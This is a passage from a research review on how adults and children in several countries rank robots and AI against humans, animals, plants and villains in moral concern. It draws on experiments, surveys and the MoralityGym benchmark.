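Students liked robot teammates and human opponents about equally. Those with the beeping discs felt less positive emotion towards their robot teammates (3.05) than towards the human opponents (3.84). But Fraune detected no difference between discs and Naos in how much students favored robot teammates over human opponents when setting the noise. The feeling of belonging to the same group set robot teammates apart from human opponents.

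Perceived experience doesn't explain the noise blasts either. The students thought human opponents had a much greater capacity for experience than robot teammates. (The article's text reverses the difference, but this is most likely a slip, since the averages are far apart.) But they rated the robots' pain from the noise about as high as the humans', perhaps because Fraune had told them the noise was equally unpleasant for both. People in other studies, who hadn't been told this, thought robots feel next to nothing.

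Assigning noise blasts is a more demanding measure than giving a rating because the students believed the consequences were real. It also required a small sacrifice, since each student had to take one of the eight levels and couldn't have a quiet level they had given to the robot. Placing an entity on the MES requires no sacrifice, and MES totals predicted real action only weakly.

People's behavior does not always favor machines, however. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, de Melo and Terada (2019) found that people readily divide humans and machines into "us" and "them", and cooperate less with the machines. Giving the machine a virtual face of a particular ethnicity reduced this bias among both Japanese and American participants, so an arbitrary cue again changed who counted as "us". Emotional expressions that signalled friendly intentions also mattered.

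ZME Science's *Westerners cheat AI agents while Japanese treat them with respect* describes two social dilemma games, in which players do best together by cooperating but each can gain by exploiting the other. Americans were much more willing to exploit an AI agent than a human, while Japanese participants cooperated about equally with both.

The results of these games probably differ from those of the noise experiments because the robot has a different role. It is the player's partner against a rival team in the noise game, but the player's counterpart in a social dilemma, where exploiting it brings a gain with little guilt. People don't always welcome a robot even on their own side. *Sharing a work team with robots* (2020) reports that in two American samples, of 1,003 and 969 people, imagining a robot among one's colleagues lowered identification with the work team.

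None of these games includes anyone whom participants revile, so it is not known how people would divide noise, money or rescue between a robot and a convicted murderer. Their choices might differ from how they rank the two on a placement task. For example, a person who puts a murderer outside the moral circle might still refuse to deafen him to spare a machine.

### An order fixed in advance

Some computer scientists have assumed a ranking instead of measuring one. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 98 small simulated worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards fewer. A software agent must reach a goal and can pull levers or push other characters along the way. The characters are humans, animals and robots.

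The benchmark scores agents against "morality chains", ranked lists of norms in which each norm outweighs everything below it. The simplest chain is to minimise the number of humans harmed, then the number of animals, then the number of robots. Each norm gets a weight. The lowest has a weight of 1, and every other weight is the sum of the weights below it, plus 1, divided by a small number that sets how fine a difference counts. With that number at 0.01, as in the researchers' worked example, the weights are:

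- **Robots:** 1
- **Animals:** (1 + 1) / 0.01 = 200
- **Humans:** (200 + 1 + 1) / 0.01 = 20,200

The agent loses 4,040 points, a fifth of 20,200, for harming one of five humans, and 1 point for destroying every robot in the scenario. No number of robots can outweigh a single person, or a single animal in a scenario of ordinary size.

Rosen and colleagues justify the order with psychological evidence that people treat harm to humans as the most serious, that concern for animals varies with how sentient or human-like they seem, and that people generally put robots at the edge of the moral circle. They also use the philosophical argument that human welfare is more complex than animal welfare, which is more complex than that of robots. Ranking robots below animals agrees with the American ratings in which every AI scored below an ant.

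The chain has a single place for all humans, so a murderer counts as much as a child. The argument from welfare supports this, because committing a crime doesn't make a person's welfare any simpler. As a description of public opinion, the chain leaves out people who would save a dog before a criminal. The benchmark has no outgroups, so it can't represent a player who favors a robot teammate over a human opponent. It also has no plants to compare with the robots.

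One version of the chain ranks avoiding harm to the agent itself, which is also a robot, below avoiding harm to animals but above avoiding harm to other robots. Rosen and colleagues defend this partly by citing moral theories that permit people to favor themselves or particular others. The same reasoning could justify favoring a robot teammate, but the chain would still put any human opponent first.

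The researchers acknowledge that a strict ranking can't represent dilemmas in which two norms have equal force. It also can't represent disagreement between raters. A single ranking for the 100 invented raters would have to put either the murderer or the robot last, which would reverse the order that at least 15 of them chose.

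## How children rank robots

The order of humans first, then animals, then robots roughly matches adults' answers. Comparing children with adults can show whether people hold this order from early on or learn it. It can also show whether children rank robots lower as they stop believing that robots can feel, since adults who think a machine is less able to feel also think it less wrong to harm it.

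### A mat with three rings

The children's version of the moral circle task has no picture of a robot, so it serves as a baseline. For *The developmental origins of moral concern*, researchers recruited 151 Australian children aged 4 to 10 at a science museum. Each child sat beside a mat with a blue inner circle for things they really cared about, a red ring around it for things they cared about a little, and a white outer ring for things they didn't care about at all.

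The experimenter held up 24 pictures in random order, asked how much the child cared about each one, and let the child place it. After every six pictures, the experimenter checked that the child still remembered what the rings meant. The pictures covered twelve categories, most of which came from the adult scale. The researchers added needy people, pets, food animals and objects.

Objects, such as shoes and plates, ranked well above villains, such as bullies. In the model, the odds of a more caring placement were about seven times as high for an object as for a villain (coefficient 1.98, 95% interval 1.53 to 2.43; e<sup>1.98</sup> ≈ 7.2). For example, a child with a 30% chance of putting a villain in one of the two inner zones would have about a 76% chance of putting an object there. The gap between objects and villains did not change with age.

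Other gaps did change with age. Younger children put humans (excluding villains) only slightly ahead of other living things, with a coefficient of 0.20, compared with 0.57 for older children. Older children cared more about sick children, people in wheelchairs and trees, and less about cats and plates. The gap between pets and food animals shrank from 1.75 among younger children to 1.00 among older children.

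Total concern stayed about the same with age, but younger children tended to care a lot or not at all, while older ones used the middle ring more. Each extra year of age raised the odds of caring at least a little about a picture by about a quarter.

The word "care" makes the position of objects hard to interpret. The researchers accept that younger children may have sorted the pictures partly by how familiar or likeable they were, and a child can be fond of a pair of shoes without thinking it is possible to wrong the shoes. The adult scale avoids this problem because it defines its zones by obligation. Still, children whose placements showed more care for humans gave slightly more of their six reward stickers to other children (a correlation of 0.17 after adjusting for age). Concern for other living things did not predict how many stickers they gave (0.02).

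If children see a robot as a manufactured object like a plate, the baseline suggests that they will care about it less as they grow older but still rank it above a bully. If they see it as a kind of person, its rank should stay the same or rise as they get older.

### A child, a dog and a robot

Sommer and colleagues (2019), in *Children's perceptions of the moral worth of live agents, robots, and inanimate objects*, included robots directly. They asked 126 Australian children aged 4 to 10 how acceptable it was to treat different entities badly. The order depended on the treatment, as Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2020), in *Children prioritize humans over animals less than adults do*, report in a summary of the study:

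- **Physical harm.** Children thought it equally wrong to hurt a child and a dog. They thought it wrong to hurt a robot too, but less so.
- **Giving the entity away.** Children thought it worse to give away a child than a dog.

The robot's position under physical harm comes from another summary of the study, in *The minds of machines* (Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir, 2023). Neither summary covers giving away a robot. The question about giving away probably measures something besides moral concern, because families sometimes rehome a dog, and a child could love dogs and still think this acceptable. Giving away a robot is even more ordinary.

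Sommer's study is the most direct evidence that children rank robots below an animal. But the animal was a dog, which children value unusually highly, so the result doesn't show how they would rank a robot against a chicken or a beetle.

Children appear to have ranked inanimate objects below the robots. Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2021) cite the study in *Developmental changes in perceived moral standing of robots* as an example of children placing robots between living things and artifacts in moral standing. They also note that older children cared less about at least some of the robots.

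### Pushing a boy, a robot and a bear

The adults who thought that a push hurt a robot called Drew no more than it hurt a toy bear were one of four samples in a larger project. The other three samples totalled 415 children. In the first experiment, Reinecke and colleagues told 116 children aged 4 to 13 the same stories, in which a boy called Matt attacks Drew. Each child again heard about only one version of Drew. Children answered yes or no, and those who said yes then chose "a teeny bit", "a little bit" or "a lot", giving scores from 0 to 3.

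| Children's average rating | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived agency | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
| Perceived experience | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| How much the act hurt Drew | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| How much trouble Matt deserves | 2.58 | 2.43 | 1.56 |

The adults had rated the robot far lower on both experience (0.34) and hurt (0.76).

The order in the hurt row is uncertain because the robot's score did not differ significantly from the boy's, and its difference from the bear's fell just short of significance. When the researchers used only the yes-or-no answers, they found no significant differences among the three victims in ratings of hurt or punishment. The sample was also uneven by age, with only one 13-year-old, so it couldn't show how answers change as children grow up.

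A larger experiment addressed this with 148 children aged 5 to 10, who each judged all three victims. The researchers also replaced the question about hurt, because a child might think that something suffers without caring that it does. They instead asked whether what Matt did was okay or not okay, and to what degree.

On average, children rated harming the robot 0.31 points more acceptable than harming the boy, and harming the toy bear 1.14 points more acceptable. The robot was much closer to the boy than to the bear. Compared with harm to the boy, older children excused harm to the robot and the bear more than younger children did. They also thought that someone who harmed a robot deserved less punishment.

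As children got older, their belief that robots can have experiences such as hunger and fear fell faster than the moral standing they gave robots. The gap between the boy and the robot widened more than three times as fast for experience as for the wrongness of harming them (coefficients of 0.34 and 0.10 on scales of the same length). Children who thought a victim had less capacity for experience were more willing to excuse harming it, and this link was stronger than the one for agency. But by age 10, many children seem to have given up much of their belief that robots get hungry or afraid, while still thinking it wrong to push one over.

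As with the adults, this disapproval may not be concern for the robot, since children may object to the damage or think pushing is against the rules. The researchers didn't ask the children to explain, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether children valued the robot for its own sake.

The 2021 conference paper analysed much the same data, split into two age groups. Both the 4-to-6-year-olds and the 7-to-9-year-olds thought it worst to harm the boy, then the robot, then the bear, and all the differences were significant. The test statistics were much larger in the older group, but that group had nearly twice as many children, so dividing each statistic by the square root of the number of children gives a fairer comparison.

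| Difference in how wrong the harm was | Ages 4 to 6 | Ages 7 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Boy over robot | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Robot over toy bear | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Boy over toy bear | 0.73 | 0.91 |

By this measure, the differences grew only modestly. The robot ranked between the boy and the bear in both groups and did not move closer to the bear.

### Four tokens

Children may also just be playing along, answering questions about a bear called Drew as if he were a character in a picture book. The first group's rating of 2.04 for the bear's hurt suggests that some did. To test whether children would give something up out of concern, Reinecke and colleagues gave 151 other children, aged 5 to 10, tokens that they could exchange for a prize. The children received four tokens for each of a boy, a robot, a toy bear and a rock, and each time decided how many to keep and how many to give away.

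The researchers had predicted that the boy would get the most, then the robot, then the bear and the rock. But the only statistically reliable differences were that the boy and the robot each got more than the rock. Children did not clearly favor the boy over the robot, or the robot over the bear.

The robot's share fell with age relative to the boy's, as did the bear's and the rock's. Children who saw more agency or experience in a recipient gave it more. Both links were weak, but they remained after the researchers adjusted for which recipient it was.

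The donations don't show whether the children were pretending, because some gave tokens to the rock. The children chose in front of an experimenter, which may have made them more generous to everything. A robot also has no use for a token, so a child who cared about robots might still keep all four. Donations therefore probably understate differences in concern, and the lack of a clear gap between the boy and the robot is weak evidence that children value them equally.

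### Alexa, Roomba and Nao

All three experiments used a humanoid robot, but the machines children know from home look quite different. Flanagan and colleagues interviewed 127 children aged 4 to 11 in the northeastern United States about Alexa, Roomba and Nao, the humanoid robot from the noise experiments. Alexa talks, Roomba moves, and Nao does both.

The researchers asked children whether each machine had physical, emotional and mental capacities, and whether it was okay to hit it or yell at it. They also described the machine doing harm, such as a Roomba running over somebody's toe, and asked whether it did so on purpose and whether it could have chosen otherwise.

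In *The minds of machines*, children's answers fell into three clusters: having experiences, having minds, and deserving moral treatment. Children credited every machine with some of these features, but older children did so less. Children's answers also differed between machines in ways that matched what each machine can do. Similarly, in earlier work, 5- and 7-year-olds showed more moral concern for a robot dog that moved by itself than for one steered by remote control.

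The answers about moral treatment formed their own cluster. If children objected to hitting Alexa only because they thought it would feel pain, these answers would probably have grouped with the answers about pain. Parents' rules against hitting things and shouting may explain part of the difference. The clusters can still be related, and other studies have found that children who see more mind in a robot also object more to mistreating it.

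The interviews didn't cover people, animals or ordinary objects, so they can't show whether children rank Alexa above a goldfish or a lamp. They do show that the decline with age extends beyond unfamiliar humanoids. Older children probably knew more about how these devices work, and the researchers suggest this knowledge could reduce the influence of a humanlike voice or lifelike movement.

### Bad robots and bad people

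*Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) included both robots and people who behave badly. Its two studies involved 36 and 38 preschoolers, most of them aged 5 or 6, at a public kindergarten in Changsha, China. The children first heard stories in which some characters behaved well and others badly. In the first study, the bad characters broke everyday rules, for instance by jumping a queue, and in the second they endangered or hurt others.

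The children then saw pictures of a vehicle heading towards one or more characters on the main road, and could press a switch to send it down a side road where others stood. Each child judged 32 of these situations and rated how appropriate the decision was, from 1 to 7. The characters in each picture were either all human or all robots, so the children never chose between a human and a robot.

The table shows the ratings from the second study.

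| Who is saved, and who is sacrificed | Humans | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Good saved, bad sacrificed | 6.59 | 6.72 |
| Good saved, good sacrificed | 5.80 | 5.92 |
| Bad saved, bad sacrificed | 2.78 | 2.28 |
| Bad saved, good sacrificed | 1.39 | 1.26 |

Children's ratings depended far more on how the characters behaved than on whether they were human. Children rated saving good robots as highly as saving good humans, but they rated saving bad humans as more appropriate than saving bad robots. Zeng and colleagues suggest that children may grant people some basic moral consideration whatever those people have done, but grant it to robots only if they behave well.

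The difference is at most half a point. By comparison, ratings for saving good characters and saving bad ones, both at the expense of bad characters, differed by about four points. The researchers did not ask whether the children thought robots could suffer, so there are other explanations, such as children thinking that a broken robot can be repaired. In the first study, with the queue-jumpers, children rated human and robot situations alike. The contrast between the two studies was not statistically significant, so the results only suggest that children distinguish humans from robots more when harm is involved.

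Preschoolers care so much about behavior that they might well save a kind robot before a cruel person, but they never faced that choice in the experiment. On the three-ring mat, children put shoes and plates above bullies, so a robot that had done nothing wrong could plausibly rank above a bully too. Zeng and colleagues also left out animals, and say that including them would help show whether children favor humans in particular or living things in general.

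### Learned late, or asked differently

The table collects the comparisons between robots and other entities. Its last row uses the adults' ratings of hurt and of AI systems.

| Age and measure | Against a person | Against toys and objects | Against animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6, wrongness of harm | Below | Above a toy bear | No comparison |
| 7 to 9, wrongness of harm | Below, by slightly more | Above a toy bear | No comparison |
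| 4 to 10, physical harm (Sommer) | Below | Apparently above | Below a dog |
| 5 to 10, tokens | No clear difference | Above a rock, no clear difference from a toy bear | No comparison |
| Adults, hurt or wrongness of harm | Far below | Level with a toy bear on hurt, above a rock on wrongness | Below an ant |

At every age, robots rank below people on questions about wrongness, and apparently above objects. Children differ from adults mainly in how far apart they place the entities, with children putting a robot close to a boy and adults putting it close to a toy.

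Part of this is a real difference between the age groups. Children and adults answered the same questions about how much the push hurt Drew, and only the children thought it hurt the robot much. But the table also mixes questions. The adults never said whether it was okay to push the robot, and the children who did were not asked how much the push hurt.

The other question that both groups answered was about punishment, and adults gave the same order as children. The gap between the boy and the robot was 0.37 points for adults and 0.15 for children. So adults have learned to deny that robots feel, but have kept much of the disapproval that children express.

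People also rank animals lower as they get older, though perhaps this happens later. Wilks and colleagues asked 207 American children aged 5 to 9 and 222 adults which of two sinking boats to save. With one person on one boat and one dog on the other, 35% of the children saved the person, 28% saved the dog and the rest couldn't decide. Among adults, 85% saved the person and 8% saved the dog. Fewer participants saved a pig, but 18% of children chose one pig over one person, compared with 3% of adults.

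The children's preference for humans did not grow significantly between the ages of 5 and 9, which suggests that most of the change comes in adolescence. Neldner and Wilks likewise conclude in their review, *How Do Children Value Animals?*, that animals' moral standing starts high and falls through late childhood, adolescence and adulthood. Robots' standing was already falling between 5 and 10. The comparison is rough, because choosing a boat differs from judging a push, and on the three-ring mat children's preference for humans over other living things did grow in the same years.

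The decline with age may also have different causes for animals and robots. Children and adults gave people, dogs and pigs similar ratings for intelligence and capacity to suffer, but made different choices about which boat to save. Wilks and colleagues suggest that adolescents absorb a social belief that humans are special. For robots, ratings of how much they can feel fall sharply with age, so part of the decline comes from a change in what people think robots are.

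Other evidence suggests that views of robots keep changing after childhood. In a 2012 experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues, children and teenagers watched an experimenter mistreat a humanoid robot. According to Reinecke and colleagues, the 15-year-olds were less likely than the 9- and 12-year-olds to see the robot as having a mind and moral standing. Zhou and colleagues (2024), whose road-accident task Zeng's team adapted, found that preschoolers prioritise humans over robots less than adults do.

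All these studies compare different people of different ages, so they can't fully separate the effects of age from those of birth year. The American adults who judged the push were 34 on average and grew up before talking speakers were common. Today's children may still have a warmer view of machines when they are adults. Birth year matters less when comparing 5- and 10-year-olds, who were born only a few years apart, so the decline within childhood is stronger evidence that children learn to place robots further out in the moral circle.

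## Whether the order holds across countries, survey panels and political views

If children learn where robots rank, people who grow up elsewhere or with other beliefs might learn a different order. Nearly every adult ranking of machines against animals or plants comes from Americans, many of whom signed up on websites that pay people to take surveys. Testing the order more widely requires comparing rankings from different groups, and the statistic usually used for this is a poor guide to what ranks last.

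### Comparing two rankings

Rank stability is the degree to which the order of entities stays the same when the sample, question or scoring changes. Researchers often measure it with Spearman's rank correlation. They rank the entities in each of two samples, take the difference between each entity's two ranks (d), square the differences and add them up. With n entities and no ties, the correlation is:

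1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Eight of the ten categories have the same rank in the American MES averages from 2016 and 2018. High-sentience animals and the environment swap sixth and seventh place, so each has a rank difference (d) of 1 and Σd² is 2. The rank correlation is 1 − 12/990, or 0.988.

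The correlation would also have been 0.988 if plants and villains had swapped places instead, because the formula depends on how far categories move but not where on the list they move. The two categories that did swap had nearly equal averages, whereas a swap between plants and villains would have overturned the finding that villains come last.

The same thing happens on a list of twelve entities, the length of the list on which Americans placed robots and AI. Swapping the last two gives a correlation of 1 − 12/1716, or 0.993. Moving the last entity up to seventh place, past five others, still gives 0.895. Reversing the whole bottom half gives 0.755, which many researchers would call strong. A high correlation mostly reflects agreement that family and neighbors come before animals and trees.

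Ranks also don't show how far apart the groups scored. In 2016, plants scored 0.04 below chickens, fish and bees and 0.47 above villains, but each gap counts as one place.

A more direct check is to resample the participants. The researcher randomly draws a new sample of the same size from the original, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and notes which entity has the lowest average. After thousands of draws, the share in which robots come last shows how easily chance could have changed the result. This requires each participant's answers, not only the averages, and it can't show how people from another country or survey panel would answer.

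### Forty-one student samples and no machine

Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023) made the widest use of the MES in *Moral expansiveness around the world*. In 2019 and 2020 they collected answers from 6,665 people (average age 21.6) at 41 universities. The paper gives the number of countries as 36 in its subtitle and 39 in its method section, most likely because the subtitle counts England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland as one.

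The study used the original 30 entities, which include no robot, chatbot or other artificial entity, but it still shows how much moral circles differ between countries. The average total was 45.93 out of 90, almost the same as in the first American sample, and about 4% of the variation in totals was between countries. Totals had a standard deviation of 13.20, so a typical country's average was only about 2.6 points from the overall average, or less than 0.1 points per entity. By comparison, the average totals of the two nearly identical American samples from 2016 differed by ten points.

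National wealth, prosperity, democracy and homicide rates had no detectable effect on the totals. Within countries, people who trusted others more had somewhat higher totals, and people who saw a wider gap between rich and poor had lower ones.

These small differences don't show that the order is the same everywhere, since different orders can give the same total. Kirkland and colleagues acknowledge analysing only overall concern, and suggest that others examine particular entities such as outgroup members, villains and the environment. Their data could show whether the order varies, since averaging each entity's score within each country would give 41 rankings to compare.

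The best evidence from outside the United States on concern for villains is the Chinese adaptation of the scale, in which villains scored far below everyone else. Zhao and colleagues also found that participants who identified more strongly with all of humanity gave more concern to the group that included foreigners and refugees (correlation 0.38), but not significantly more to villains.

The Chinese list had no plant or machine that could have ranked below the villains. The researchers also replaced "member of opposing political party" with "member of a different organization" to suit the setting. Such changes make a rank correlation between countries harder to interpret, because the lists no longer contain the same entities.

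### Robots in Japan and the United States

AI has also ranked low on legal questions in the United States. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 1,061 adults about nine groups, including animals, the environment, corporations, unions and people living in the far future. Only about a third would give sentient AI legal personhood or the right to bring a lawsuit in at least some cases, the lowest share for any group.

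There seems to be no study of adults outside the United States that rates machines beside animals or plants. The nearest substitute is Sommer's study of Australian children, who thought it less wrong to hurt a robot than a dog. In *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, Harris and Anthis (2021) found 294 academic works on the topic. Researchers at American institutions produced 36% of them, and psychologists led only 7%.

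The largest study to compare countries covers only robots. For *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (2023), Ikari, Sato and colleagues surveyed 1,802 people in the United States and 1,979 in Japan, with an average age of about 38 in each country. Participants saw pictures of three humanoid robots and read 13 short scenes in which somebody mistreats a robot, for example by repeatedly shooting at it with a pellet gun. They rated each scene from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable).

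Japanese participants objected more than American participants, by 0.54 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 70% of Japanese participants would be above the American average.

The Japanese and US samples did not differ significantly in animistic habits or in how readily they saw human qualities in nonhuman things. Animism, the belief that objects can have life or a soul, is part of the Shinto tradition and a popular explanation for Japanese warmth towards robots. A measure combining animistic habits with the tendency to see human qualities in nonhuman things was associated with more care for robots in Japan (standardised coefficient 0.19) and slightly less in the United States (−0.06).

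Americans scored higher than Japanese participants on anthropocentrism, the view that humans stand above the rest of the world. Americans who held this view more strongly cared less about robots (−0.22). Ikari and colleagues consider this the main source of the difference between the countries. In Japan, the link was weak, and the article describes it as negative but gives a positive coefficient (0.06).

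The survey doesn't show whether the Japanese participants cared more about robots in particular or about mistreatment in general, because Ikari and colleagues left out scenes with human victims to keep the survey manageable. Americans scored higher on empathic concern for other people, which counts against the idea that the Japanese sample was more empathetic overall. But disapproval of vandalism or bad manners could also raise the ratings.

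Robots may also rank higher when people judge scenes of abuse than when they place entities in a moral circle. Ikari and colleagues cite research by Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) in which people found abusing a robot about as unacceptable as abusing a human. A person can find both equally unacceptable and still place the robot far from the center of the moral circle.

The Japanese difference gives a rough idea of how much culture might change a machine's rating. In the AIMS survey, Americans rated sentient AI about 1.2 standard deviations below animals. If Japanese adults rated sentient AI 0.54 standard deviations higher than Americans did on that question, and rated animals the same, the gap would shrink by a little under half, and sentient AI would still rank below animals in general. Ikari and colleagues propose using a moral circle task to compare robots with humans in future research.

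### Prolific against a national panel

Differences between survey samples within one country can be almost as large. In the 2024 wave of AIMS, the Sentience Institute gave the questionnaire to 1,510 American adults recruited through Prolific as well as to its usual Ipsos sample. It used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity. The two samples' answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions.

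| Average rating | Ipsos | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Mental capacities of current AI (0 to 100) | 45.61 | 40.62 |
| Concern for eleven kinds of AI (1 to 5) | 2.94 | 2.51 |
| Concern for the treatment of sentient AI (1 to 7) | 3.98 | 3.79 |
| Support for activism on behalf of sentient AI (1 to 7) | 3.81 | 3.58 |
| Caution about developing sentient AI (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 4.51 |
| Threat from AI (1 to 7) | 4.72 | 4.47 |

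The 0.43-point gap in concern for the eleven kinds of AI is about four times the rise in concern for digital brains between 2021 and 2023. Judging from the published margins of error, the gap is about 0.45 standard deviations, close to the difference between Japan and the United States. Ikari and colleagues recruited in both countries through the survey company Qualtrics. If its Japanese and American panels differ as Prolific and Ipsos do, part of the difference between countries could come from the panels.

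Pauketat and colleagues tested whether the panels differed because different kinds of people join them. The Prolific sample was more liberal, less religious, more educated and lower-income. It was also much more familiar with AI, since 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% in the Ipsos sample.

The researchers used the Oaxaca-Blinder method, which splits the gap between two groups' averages into a part that measured characteristics explain and a part they don't. It estimates how strongly each characteristic is associated with the answers, then multiplies this by how much the groups differ on that characteristic.

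For the eleven kinds of AI, characteristics such as age, income, politics and experience with AI explained only 4.3% of the gap between the Prolific and Ipsos samples. For the treatment of sentient AI, they explained −120%, because a sample with Prolific's characteristics should have scored about 0.23 points higher than the Ipsos sample but scored 0.19 lower. Researchers therefore can't correct a Prolific sample by adjusting for these characteristics, since the gap comes mostly from something the survey didn't measure.

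If the Ipsos sample is closer to the general public, Prolific studies underestimate concern for AI. Both the study that placed robots farther out than the apple tree and the one that ranked every AI below an ant recruited through Prolific. The Ipsos sample did match the census better on most characteristics, but its incomes were somewhat higher than the population's, with 47% reporting at least $100,000 against 39% in the census.

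It is still unclear which panel's figures are more accurate. Ipsos participants gave higher average ratings on all six measures, including threat and caution as well as concern, possibly because they agree with statements more readily or choose higher numbers. This can't explain everything, because fewer of them thought that sentient AI is possible (35%, compared with 41% on Prolific). But if it explains much of the gap, Prolific's lower figures may be more accurate. Ipsos participants would then probably rate animals and plants higher too, which would leave the order unchanged.

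All six measures concern AI, so they don't show whether Prolific users also care less about other beings. The gap on the treatment of sentient AI is only about 0.14 standard deviations, far too small to bring sentient AI level with animals. If placements of robots vary as much as those of high-sentience animals did in 2016, a shift of 0.14 to 0.45 standard deviations is about 0.1 to 0.35 points on the MES. That could still reverse the order of robots, apple trees and murderers if their averages are close.

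### Politics, religion, diet and familiarity with AI

Politics seems to affect both how much moral concern people show overall and how they rank the things on a list. Across the 41 student samples, economically conservative participants had slightly lower totals, while social conservatism made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for the other characteristics. In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, conservatives gave a larger proportion of their moral units to humans than liberals did. This stronger preference for humans would push machines down together with animals and trees.

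Each step towards conservatism on a five-point scale goes with a drop of about 0.16 points in concern for the treatment of sentient AI, measured from 1 to 7. This is a rough estimate, based on the share of the gap between survey panels that politics accounts for. The difference between "very liberal" and "very conservative" respondents is about 0.65 points, or 0.4 standard deviations, which is a third of the gap between sentient AI and animals. Politics made almost no difference to concern for the eleven kinds of AI.

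Ikari and colleagues found that people with stronger religious beliefs cared slightly less about robots in the United States (−0.07) but slightly more in Japan (0.08). These effects disappeared once the analysis included anthropocentrism and animism, so religion may affect concern for robots mainly through the views of humans and objects that go with it.

Someone who puts humans above everything else would probably rank both robots and trees lower, and someone who believes that objects have souls might rank both higher, so neither view seems likely to move robots past trees. Ikari and colleagues suggest that such animism could increase moral care for trees.

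The evidence on diet is thinner because it rests on the few vegans in the 2021 AIMS survey. They showed more concern for AI, but they presumably also care more about animals. If the difference is larger for animals, as it may be, the gap between animals and AI would be wider among vegans than among meat-eaters.

People more familiar with AI show more concern for it in some comparisons and less in others. Pauketat and colleagues found that in 2021, owning a robot or AI device did not predict concern for AI, but reading or watching more about AI, from science fiction to news, predicted five of their six measures of moral consideration. People who encountered AI more often also gave slightly higher moral patiency ratings to the 14 named systems. Yet Prolific users, who had far more experience with AI than the Ipsos sample, showed less concern. Within a group, the people most interested in AI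 may be the most sympathetic to it, while some other difference may lower concern among Prolific users.

None of these studies reports separate rankings of machines, animals, plants and villains for liberals and conservatives, believers and atheists, or frequent and rare users of AI. In the twelve-entity study by Pauketat and Anthis, people who placed robots higher tended to place the apple tree higher too, but not the murderer. A background that makes people more generous to nonhumans in general would therefore tend to raise robots and trees together and leave the murderer where he was. This suggests that robots are more likely to trade places with murderers than with trees as the sample changes. An attitude that singles out machines, such as substratism, could also move robots relative to trees.
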